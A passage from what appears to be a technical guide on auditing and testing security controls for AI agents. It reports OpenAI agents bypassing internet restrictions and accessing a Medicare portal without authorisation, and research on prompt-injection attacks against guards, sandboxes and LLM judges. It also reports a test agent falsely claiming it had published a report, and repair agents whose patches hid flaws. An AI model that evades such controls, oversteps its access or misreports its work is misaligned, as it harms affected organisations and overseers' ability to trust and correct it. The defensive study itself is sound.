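A patch can stop a crash and leave the flaw in place, as an example from an older benchmark shows. The part of a Ruby interpreter that translates programs miscounted a command's arguments, which later crashed the part that runs the translated program. The agent added a check at the point of the crash. That stopped the reported crash, but the translator still miscounted arguments, so a similar command could cause a crash elsewhere.

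Guards like this one were the most common failure. They made up 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed the fuller test. In other cases an agent deleted the feature that contained the flaw or added a check so broad that it rejected valid input. People who write gateway rules make much the same mistakes. A patch that blocks one crashing input is an interim control, and the danger is that a company will record it as a repair and remove the rule that was protecting its systems.

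The percentages probably understate how well agents repair ordinary flaws, because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lies away from the point of the crash. But when the researchers checked the Codex patches that passed the fuller test by hand, they found that 7.1% still left part of the cause in place. They also had a correct version of each program to compare with, which a company with a new flaw doesn't have. The company can compare the patched program with the old one, but it can't tell from that comparison whether a change is unwanted or required by a correct repair.

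None of the tasks involved an agent's permissions, so the results are weak evidence of how well an AI agent would repair the email tool. They do support testing such a repair with new attacks and legitimate traffic before removing the interim rule.

### Suspending a system

OpenAI used suspension as an interim control in September 2026, after an agent in one of its training runs got around restrictions on internet access. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI permanently ended that run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It would lift the pause after confirming that the gap was closed and carrying out further attack tests.

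OpenAI knew which gap the agent had used and could have closed it and carried on, but blocking one known route is a weak response when several controls fall short at once. Its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident cast doubt on the network controls behind the first assumption. The automatic stop also failed, and staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. That delay shows that a company that relies on being able to suspend its agent should practise doing it.

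The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the pause at 11 days, which would mean it began on 20 September, the date of the incident. However, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to halt development to Friday 25 September, so the wider suspension may have lasted only six days.

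The tests during the pause found much more than the original gap. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept a few internet connections for services such as logging and authentication, and that its attacking agents found weaknesses in "almost every one" of those services. If OpenAI had closed only the known gap, it would have resumed training with the others still open.

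A company can also lift a suspension in stages. After an earlier two-week pause following the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI restarted smaller training runs and evaluations first and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The fictional company could bring back a suspended support agent for a tenth of its tickets, with a person reading every email, before restoring the rest.

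Suspension is expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that its stricter security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though these came from engineering work as well as pauses. Condon reports that the company expects to pause again as new problems emerge. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would make it harder to end a suspension merely because it has become expensive.

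Outside confirmation of OpenAI's repairs is limited. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that neither had verified the fixes.

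OpenAI replaced the pause with a narrower restriction, under which its most capable models train without internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still described this as the company's approach on 18 November. The restriction is due to last until OpenAI considers its safeguards adequate, a much vaguer condition than the two it set for ending the pause.

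## Auditing the controls and the repairs

METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's fixes. At the fictional company, by contrast, an assessor re-tested the email tool's repair on day 26. But the company still has only the gateway team's assurance that the interim rule covered every email from day 6 onwards.

An auditor, ideally someone who neither runs the gateway nor made the repair, tries to answer four questions:

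1. Did every action pass through the control?
2. Did the control apply the current rule?
3. Did somebody verify each repair?
4. Did anything harmful pass unnoticed?

An audit relies mainly on records of past events, so it depends on what the company chose to record. Testing the controls with staged attacks is a separate job.

### The record of one action

The auditor has to be able to follow an action from the original request to its effect. In Podala Narasimha's design, every step carries the same identifier, from the alert that starts the agent's work to the entry in the server's own audit log. For one of the support agent's emails, the linked record could look like this:

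| Link | What to record | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Ticket number, customer, time | Ticket system |
| Model call | Versions of the model and prompt; text in and out | Gateway |
| Tool call | Tool's name, exact arguments, fingerprint of the tool's definition | Gateway |
| Rule | Version that applied, and its decision | Gateway |
| Approval | Who approved which exact call, and when | Approval system |
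| Effect | Message sent, recipients, agent responsible | Mail server |

The gateway writes half of these entries, so a faulty gateway could produce a neat but incorrect record. The mail server, which the gateway doesn't control, keeps a second record of the same email. That record is much less useful if every department's agent logs in with one shared account. Podala Narasimha avoids this by having the gateway exchange the user's login token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent.

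The agent must not be able to alter any of these records, because a hijacked agent could delete the entry for an email it had just sent. Attackers on ordinary computers also tamper with logs. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models respond to break-ins by staging ten attacks on cloud machines. The attacks were chosen to resemble those on 372 real machines, and in three of the ten, the attacker cleared or cut short a log.

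The company should therefore keep the record on a separate system where the agent's login cannot write or delete entries. The record can include the agent's own explanation of what it did, but only as a claim to check against the other entries.

Administrators can also tamper with logs. A common protection is to give each entry a fingerprint that depends on the one before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

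Here H is the function that computes the fingerprint. If someone edits entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the gateway should send its latest one to a system under a different login, perhaps every hour. The auditor can then detect a change to anything more than an hour old. The fingerprints can't reveal an action that was never logged.

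### Comparing the gateway's log with the database's

The auditor looks for missing actions by comparing two logs. Suppose that over five days the gateway logs 9,700 tool calls by the support agent to look something up in the customer database, and the database logs 10,000 lookups from the same agent's identity. The 300 extra lookups, 3% of the database's total, appear to need explaining.

The actual number is probably higher, because the gateway also logs calls that it refuses. If it refused 100 of the 9,700, only 9,600 should have reached the database, and 400 lookups need explaining. The totals can even match by accident, if the gateway refuses 100 calls and another 100 lookups bypass it. The auditor should therefore match individual entries by their shared identifier.

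Suppose 250 of the 400 are automatic retries after a timeout, and 110 are second queries for calls that needed two. The other 40 have no gateway entry. They all came at night from one laptop, where somebody had copied the agent's database password into a script.

One of the forty lookups could have returned the whole customer list, so the auditor has to see what each one returned, even though they make up only 0.4% of the total. The company should also replace the password and make the database accept the new one only from the gateway.

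Perfect agreement between the logs would be reassuring only about this one identity. If an employee had connected an agent to the database under her own login, neither log would show that its lookups came from an agent. An auditor can search for such cases among staff accounts that behave oddly, for instance by making hundreds of lookups an hour through the night.

### Checking which rule applied

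The gateway can check an action against an outdated rule. Suppose the company's gateway runs on four servers, and the new email rule reached only three of them on day 6. If the servers share the work equally, the fourth handles 500 of the 2,000 daily emails, and the agent can still send those to anyone.

Each entry includes the rule's version, so the auditor can compare it with the version that should have applied at that time. If the error lasted two days, about 1,000 emails went out under the old rule. The auditor checks the recipients of those emails against the new rule and reads any email it would have blocked. In the replay before the rule's introduction, the corrected version blocked four emails in 10,000, so more than one or two blocked emails in this batch would be suspicious.

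A gateway can pass this check and still leave the weakness open. Between day 0 and day 6, the gateway correctly applied its current rule to every email, but that rule permitted the email tool by name. An auditor also has to check whether the rule still fits the tool. Podala Narasimha's gateway stores a fingerprint of each tool's description and arguments at approval, and isolates the server that provides the tool if the fingerprint changes. If the record included this fingerprint, the auditor could see that the tool had changed on day 0 without a change to its rule.

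### What counts as closure evidence

Salomon and colleagues accept four grounds for closing a finding: the agent can no longer cause the harmful effect, it can cause only a smaller one, a reliable check stands in the way, or somebody has explicitly accepted the risk. The evidence has to show that a withdrawn credential no longer works, or that no agent can still run a removed plugin. Better logging doesn't close a finding about excessive authority, because the agent keeps the same powers.

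The disappearance of one attack pattern is much weaker evidence that a repair worked. In the ranking example, the support agent had about a 30% chance of being successfully attacked each month, so about 70% of months would pass without a successful attack even with no repair. Alerts can also stop because attackers have changed their wording.

Re-tests can mislead in the same way, because a test ticket that works only 5% of the time will usually fail even with no repair. A better test bypasses the model. The assessor calls the email tool directly, with the support agent's credentials and a stranger's address, and checks whether the tool refuses. She should also make the same call before the repair to confirm that it succeeds. Otherwise, an expired test password could cause a refusal that she mistakes for a successful repair.

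AI models that help with repairs seem prone to skipping this step. Wang and colleagues gave 23 models a copy of a compromised machine's disk, along with the alerts and scan results from its security software, and asked for reports on the attack and a repair plan. Three AI judges scored the results against 280 checkpoints, and a human expert who graded a sample agreed closely with them.

Every model was better at finding problems than at planning repairs. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest scores, with 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning, though it refused to work on one of the ten machines. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% and 36.0%. Many plans began with a correct step, such as stopping a malicious program, but left out the rest. Plans rarely included checks that the fixes worked or that the machine's normal services still ran.

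Security software on one of the machines raised two alerts, both about the attacker's live connection. The attacker had also set up four mechanisms for getting back in or restarting his program, none of which triggered an alert. A responder who cut the connection would clear both alerts but leave all four mechanisms in place.

The models averaged only 31.8% for planning in the category that includes verification. This category also covers tasks such as tracing the attack and assessing its effect on the business, so the score doesn't measure verification alone. Wang and colleagues graded written plans that nobody carried out, so the study measures advice rather than finished repairs.

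Written procedures helped a good deal. With a procedure that Wang and colleagues drew from an incident-response team's work, GPT-5.4's planning score on one machine rose from 26% to 83%. But GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on another machine, perhaps because the model stopped searching when it reached the end of the procedure. A company that lets an AI model repair its systems should at least require a named person to record what was re-tested, on which systems and when.

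### What a random review can show

All the checks so far can succeed while the rules allow something harmful. The simplest way to look for this is to read some of the actions that the gateway allowed. Suppose the auditor draws 300 at random and finds no violation. If the true share of violations is p, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.0099, so the 95% upper bound on the share of violations is roughly 1%. Dividing 3 by the number reviewed gives an approximation of this bound.

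The support agent sends 60,000 emails in a 30-day month, so an upper limit of one percent means the clean review is compatible with up to about 600 bad ones. The review also provides almost no evidence about rare attacks. If exactly one email that month leaked data, a sample of 300 has a 0.5% chance of containing it. The auditor would need to read 57,000 emails to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

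The bound also assumes that the reviewer recognises every violation. If she notices only half of them, the bound doubles to about 2%. The sample comes from the gateway's log, so it leaves out everything that bypassed the gateway, such as the script on the laptop.

A targeted review is better for finding rare attacks. A program can check all 60,000 emails for simple signs of trouble, and a person can read the ones most likely to be harmful. An attacker who takes over a customer's account will often change the email address first. If 200 emails went to addresses that customers had changed in the past week, the auditor could read them all. She couldn't use those 200 to estimate the rate among all emails, so a small random review makes sense as well.

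Refused actions deserve review too. Podala Narasimha regards a sudden rise in refused calls as a strong sign of an attempted injection, and a review that samples only allowed actions would miss that rise.

### Two late discoveries

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show how long harmful actions can go unnoticed, even at a company that records a great deal. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

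OpenAI then began a review of earlier activity by its models, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The review found that in June an agent had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent had been researching spending on medicine as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the following dates from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

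| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
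| 24 September | The government announces the incident | 97 |

Some accounts date the access to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States.

Neither organisation noticed the access at the time. OpenAI found it later by reviewing what it described as billions of evaluation and training runs. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian investigation will also examine why the government's systems failed to detect it.

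The 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email are harder to excuse than the first 54. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking before reporting a break-in by its own system had some merit, but the portal's owner could have checked too, and had more reason to hurry because anyone else might have found the same flaw in the meantime. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary hearing that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports.

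The email went to an address where the public can report security problems, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Companies that run agents could find out in advance whom to call at the organisations their agents deal with. They could also add the date they told the affected party to their record of each weakness.

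OpenAI reported no evidence that its agent had accessed patients' records. Such a statement is more reliable when the logs are complete, because an unrecorded action leaves no evidence. ITPro's report that the portal doesn't hold individuals' private data is a stronger reason to believe that the agent didn't access patients' records. The agent did see other data, including aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

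### From audit results to new findings

A failed audit check should open a finding with an owner and a target date, as any other weakness would. At the fictional company, the script on the laptop becomes one finding and the gateway server with the old rule becomes another. If a re-test shows that a repair didn't work, the old finding reopens and keeps its original start date, because a new finding would make the exposure window look shorter than it was.

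The auditor should also ask where else the same fault could exist. If one password ended up in a script, others may have too. OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face attack followed this reasoning, and the Medicare access was one of its findings. The company then announced that it was examining tests back to November 2025, would monitor training more closely, and would notify affected parties immediately. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* adds that a new task force will focus on notification and coordination with the government.

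In Australia, the incident led to a review of how agencies handle AI-related security incidents. The minister responsible for the portal, which ran on an old system, also asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected government site. The move would address the underlying weakness, which blocking OpenAI's agents would have left open to others.

### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act sets logging rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, who develop the system or put their name to it, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change this period.

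These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. An ordinary customer-support agent is probably not high-risk, but it could become so if the company let it decide who gets credit.

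Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. A company that only runs an agent on someone else's model should check whether the law's definitions include it before planning around that date.

The legal minimum of six months is a short time to keep logs for an audit. OpenAI found the Medicare access after 54 days, when it would still have been in the logs. But a review in October 2026 that goes back to November 2025 needs eleven months of logs, and a company that kept only the minimum would have deleted almost half of them.

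### How much to keep, and for how long

Storage is cheaper than people often fear. If each of the support agent's 2,000 daily tickets produces two megabytes of records, mostly text that passes to and from the model, a year of records takes up about 1.5 terabytes. At an assumed price of $25 per terabyte per month, storing all of it costs under $40 a month. Storing records of the same size for a billion test runs would cost $50,000 a month, so a large AI developer has more reason to be selective about what it keeps.

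Privacy is the better argument against keeping complete logs. They contain every complaint, address and account detail the agent has handled, which makes them in effect a second customer database. An attacker who steals them can get this data without having to trick the agent. More staff may also have access to the logs than to the original database.

The company can reduce this danger by keeping two kinds of record for different periods. It could keep the short entries, with identifiers, rule versions and decisions, for two years and delete the full text of tickets and emails after six months. After a year, the auditor could still match the gateway's log with the database's, but she couldn't read an old email to see whether it leaked anything. The company could also remove passwords and card numbers before anything reaches the log, since the auditor seldom needs them.

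Deletion also has to work with the chain of fingerprints. If the chained entries contain a customer's text, deleting it looks like tampering. The company can store the text elsewhere and put only its fingerprint in the chain, so that deleting the text doesn't break the chain. An ordinary fingerprint gives little protection to something as short as an email address, because anyone can calculate the fingerprints of a million likely addresses and compare them with the one in the chain. A fingerprint that also depends on a secret key prevents this, as long as the key isn't stored with the log.

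## Testing the layers together

An audit examines what the controls did with past requests, most of which were honest. To find out how well the controls stop attacks, the company has to attack a copy of its agent with the controls on, then again with some of them off, and compare the results.

### The basic comparison

The tester sends the same attacks and ordinary tickets to the support agent with no controls, with each control alone, and with all controls together. Suppose the company tests its guardrail classifier and gateway rules with 200 attacks and 500 ordinary tickets. As in the earlier attack tests, an attack succeeds if made-up customer data reaches the company's test mailbox.

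| Controls switched on | Successful attacks, of 200 | Ordinary tickets that fail, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 10 |
| Classifier | 20 | 15 |
| Gateway rules | 30 | 20 |
| Both | 8 | 24 |

The first row is the baseline needed to interpret the others. The agent fails ten tickets without either control, so the two controls together account for 14 of the 24 failures in the last row. Likewise, an attack that would have failed without a control shouldn't count as one the control stopped.

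Many attacks fail even without a control because the model refuses, so a tester can mistakenly credit a control for the failure. Using only attacks that have worked once doesn't prevent this, because an attack that works half the time will still fail in about half of the later runs. The tester can avoid the problem by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the run. *Bounded Agents* did this, so each of its 200 attacks would succeed unless a control stopped it.

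The tester should check what arrived in the mailbox, which files changed and which records the database returned, because a control's log shows what it blocked, but the data may have left by another route. A unique marker, added to the made-up records before each run, makes any leak easy to recognise and trace to its run.

The attacks also have to be the same in every row. Researchers often write new attacks against each defence, which tests something different. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that two safeguards may then fail on the same harmful goal even though each would have stopped the message that got past the other. They acknowledge that an earlier version of their study confused failing on the same goal with failing on the same message. That version appears to be the source of the correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 that *Evaluate the Stack,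 Not the Layer* cites, so those figures are weaker evidence about two controls that read the same email than they seem.

Testing all the controls together is necessary even when each one has done well on its own. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards for chat models. Based on tests of each safeguard alone, they would have expected the combination to refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but it refused 83%. More attacks also got through than expected from those tests.

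At the fictional company, the tester can check for such interference by running the same attacks against each control alone and then against both together. If eight attacks get past the classifier alone and also past the gateway rules alone, eight should get past both together. If 12 do, one control is probably making the other worse, for instance by removing text that the other needs.

### Estimating the conditional miss rate

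In this test, the classifier missed 20 of the 200 attacks, and the gateway rules missed eight of those 20, a conditional miss rate of 40%. Across all 200 attacks, the rules missed only 30, or 15%.

Twenty attacks are a small sample, so the 95% interval for the 40% is wide, roughly 22% to 61% by the Wilson method. The company can be fairly confident that the rules do worse on the attacks the classifier misses, because even 22% is above 15%, but it can't tell whether they miss a quarter of those attacks or more than half. The share of all attacks that get past both layers is 4%, with an interval of about 2% to 8%.

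To estimate a rate p to within a margin d, the tester needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

attacks that get past the first control. For a rate near 40% and a margin of ten percentage points, n is 92. The classifier misses one attack in ten, so the tester needs about 920 attacks to obtain 92 misses. A margin of five points would take about 3,700.

The tester can save time by running all 920 attacks through the classifier alone, which takes about a second each, and running the full test only on the attacks the classifier misses. Writing 920 different attacks is harder than running them. If the 92 missed attacks consist of nine tricks in about ten wordings each, and the gateway rules treat every wording of a trick alike, testing all 92 provides little more information than testing one wording of each trick.

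*Evaluate the Stack* has larger counts, from 560 actions that its test sets label as dangerous. Two LLM judges missed 59 each, including 29 that both missed. Each judge therefore missed 49% of the actions the other missed, but only 10.5% of all the actions. A set of written rules missed 75 actions, and one of the judges missed seven of those, or 9%. Adding the rules to that judge would therefore leave seven actions missed, compared with 29 after adding the second judge, even though the rules missed more actions on their own.

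This gives qualified support for combining controls that work differently. The rules missed 46 of 87 actions in areas they hadn't been written for. The advantage also shrank on 558 risky commands from another research team, and each control missed most of them. None of the tests involved an attacker who adapted to the controls.

### Five configurations of one coding agent

In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) ran the kind of comparison described above on a coding agent that could read and write files, run commands and send web requests. Each attack was an instruction planted in material, such as a project's documentation, that the agent read during a small task.

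The researchers compared five configurations:

1. No control.
2. A guard that checks each proposed tool call. For web requests, it checks only the destination.
3. A restrictive sandbox with no network connection and with protected files that the agent can't change.
4. The guard and the sandbox, plus a mediator. The mediator is a program outside the sandbox that sends the web requests the guard approves.
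5. The same as the fourth, except that the mediator also refuses requests containing a complete line from the file that holds the secret.

Singh and Srinivasa put a new secret in each run. They counted a run as harmful if the secret reached either of two test services, the agent contacted the forbidden one, or a protected file changed. They checked for harm using the requests the services received and fingerprints of the files. They ran every task twice in each configuration. The first group had seven attacks and four ordinary tasks, for 110 runs, and the second had 18 attacks and 12 ordinary tasks, for 300 runs.

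| Configuration | Harm, 110-run group | Ordinary tasks completed | Harm, 300-run group | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with the line check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

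The sandbox alone showed no harm in either group, but it failed every ordinary task that required an upload. The mediator restored all of those uploads, but it also delivered the secret whenever the agent obeyed a planted instruction to include it in a request to the approved service. Adding the guard and the mediator to the sandbox raised the number of harmful runs in the 300-run group from zero to four and allowed 12 more tasks to be completed.

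Singh and Srinivasa conclude that permission to send to a destination does not cover the content sent there. The guard had access to the body of each request, but its rule didn't examine it. The line check examined the body and stopped the leaks in the first group. In the second group, the secret still leaked in both runs of one task, in a form the check didn't detect.

The support agent's recipient rule has the same gap, which the narrower database login mostly covers.

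The researchers ran an 80-run follow-up with two named products. SafeAgents was the guard, with a scanner and an LLM judge, and OpenShell was the sandbox. The runs covered six attacks and two ordinary tasks. The judge failed to return a usable verdict in 12 runs, which were left unscored, so 68 valid runs remain. The third column below shows the harm if every unscored run is counted as harmful.

| Configuration | Harm in valid attack runs | Worst case | Ordinary tasks completed |
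|---|---|---|---|
| Neither restriction | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 4 of 4 |
| SafeAgents | 4 of 8 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 4 |
| OpenShell | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 4 |
| Both | 0 of 9 | 3 of 12 | 2 of 4 |
| Both, with a mediator | 2 of 7 | 7 of 12 | 4 of 4 |

The pattern is the same as before, but the unscored runs make it hard to say how well the guard works. The judge seems to have failed because it reached its limit on answer length. When the researchers repeated the 18 requests that had reached the judge, it hit the limit on the same 12 before giving a verdict. With a higher limit, it decided to block all 18. The guard fails closed, so it had also blocked those 12 calls in the original runs, and anyone counting blocks would have credited the judge with 18 good decisions when it had made six.

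Singh and Srinivasa also tried a mediator that forwards only a short list of approved messages. It stopped both attack runs, but it also stopped both ordinary uploads because the agent had written a line break differently from the approved version. After each of the four refusals, the agent said it had published the report. When the mediator was corrected to accept harmless formatting differences, it let both uploads through and still stopped both attacks. A list of approved messages works when the message is fixed, but not for a support agent that writes a different reply to every customer.

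The study shows that these failures can occur, but it is weak evidence of how common they are. Singh and Srinivasa work for a private laboratory, Suprep AI Labs. They used one small model, wrote the tasks themselves and didn't adapt the attacks to the controls. Even with no control, 24 of the 36 attack runs in the larger group did no harm. The sandboxed configurations also included a few checks that ran before a call reached the sandbox, so the sandbox may not account for all of the improvement.

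The zeros are also weaker evidence than they look. If all 36 runs were independent, seeing no harmful ones would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. But the runs are 18 attacks with two attempts each. If the second attempts add no information, the limit is about 15%, and it applies only to attacks like these.

### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker studies the controls and changes the attack until it works. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of twelve published defences, although most of the twelve had stopped nearly every attack in their original tests.

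Those twelve defences try either to make the model resist planted instructions or to recognise the instructions in text. Rules on tool calls may be harder to defeat, since rewording a ticket doesn't make a stranger's address match the customer's. Narisetty and colleagues found that Progent, which enforces such rules, reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. The study's title calls such rules "out-of-band" because they work outside the model, but they are inline enforcement. The results are encouraging but weak evidence, because the test used one small model and one handwritten type of attack. The researchers also work for a private company.

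The fictional company could first run its 200 fixed attacks, then give a tester who didn't build the controls a full description of them and a set number of attempts on the copy. It has to report the number of attempts with the result. Narisetty and colleagues quote success rates for adaptive attacks on coding agents using Claude Opus 4.5, an older model. The attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time. Some cases are evidently much harder to break with repeated attempts than others, so the company can't calculate the result of a hundred attempts from the result of one.

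The company should also keep some attacks secret from the people who write the rules. If the gateway team sees all 200 and adjusts its rules to them, the next test will mostly measure how well the rules block attacks the team has already seen.

### Planting a weakness

So far the tests have covered only enforcement. To test the other steps, the company can plant a harmless weakness, tell almost nobody, and time how long staff take to find, rank, contain and repair it, then close the finding.

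For example, the exercise's organiser adds two new agents to the platform that runs the company's real ones. Both use a copy of the email tool that accepts any recipient. Their databases contain only made-up customers, and the mail server sends all their email to a mailbox the company controls. One manager knows about the exercise and can stop it. The organiser records how to remove everything and sets a date for doing so, because a planted weakness may become a real vulnerability if everybody forgets about it.

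The exercise uses the same dates as a real weakness, plus one for ranking. The results might be:

| Step | The clock stops when | Days after planting |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A finding names the open recipient field | 9 |
| Ranking | The finding has an owner and a priority | 12 |
| Containment | The organiser's test email no longer arrives from either agent | 13 |
| Repair | The tool refuses the email with the interim control off | 27 |
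| Closure | Somebody has re-tested both agents and closed the finding | 30 |

Here the finding went three days without an owner, and the gateway team then contained it in one day. Assigning owners faster would have saved more time than writing rules faster.

The organiser should send the test emails herself, because the gateway's record shows when a rule became active but not whether it works. She should wait until somebody has opened a finding, since emails to a strange address might alert the log monitor and make discovery look faster than it was. She can test the monitor in a separate exercise.

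Ranking is the hardest step to test fairly, because an analyst who notices that the customers are made up would be right to give the finding a low priority. The organiser then has to reveal the exercise and ask the analyst to treat the data as real. The times recorded after that are probably shorter than usual, because people who know about a test tend to work faster.

One exercise also proves little. If staff find ten planted weaknesses out of ten within two weeks, the company can be 95% confident only that they would find at least 74% of similar ones in that time. This figure applies only to weaknesses like the planted ones, so the planted ones should vary. They could include an agent missing from the inventory, a login with too much access, and an old rule on one of the gateway's servers.

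### Results that should raise doubts

Someone who reviews the company's tests should be suspicious of any of the following:

- No attack got through with the controls on, but hardly any got through with them off.
- The ordinary tasks barely use the powers that the controls restrict. Only one of the four ordinary tasks in Singh and Srinivasa's first group needed an upload. Without that task, the sandbox would have appeared to cost nothing.
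- The results count a request for human review as a caught attack, but nobody does the reviews. One judge in *Evaluate the Stack* missed 1.4% of dangerous actions when such requests counted as caught and 9.8% when they didn't. The choice reversed five of the study's conclusions.
- The records don't show which model answered. In the same study, the provider used a different version from the one requested for 50 of one judge's 112 batches. In 36 of them, the only sign was a field naming the version.
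- Somebody improved one control and re-tested only that control. An extra set of rules reduced the rule layer's miss rate in that study from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught nothing that had got past any combination of three judges.
- An automated attacker found no way through, but it never made a start. *RAISED* (2026) describes a program that improves its attacks by learning from partial success. Against most of the defended models it had no success to learn from, and the researchers rightly declined to count this as evidence that the defences were robust.
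- Every attack finishes within one session. The tests should also include slower ones, like the refund note in Chu's example.
- Staff closed the finding for a planted weakness while the second agent could still email strangers. The company may have closed real findings in the same way, so the reviewer should ask for re-tests of several that its records list as repaired.
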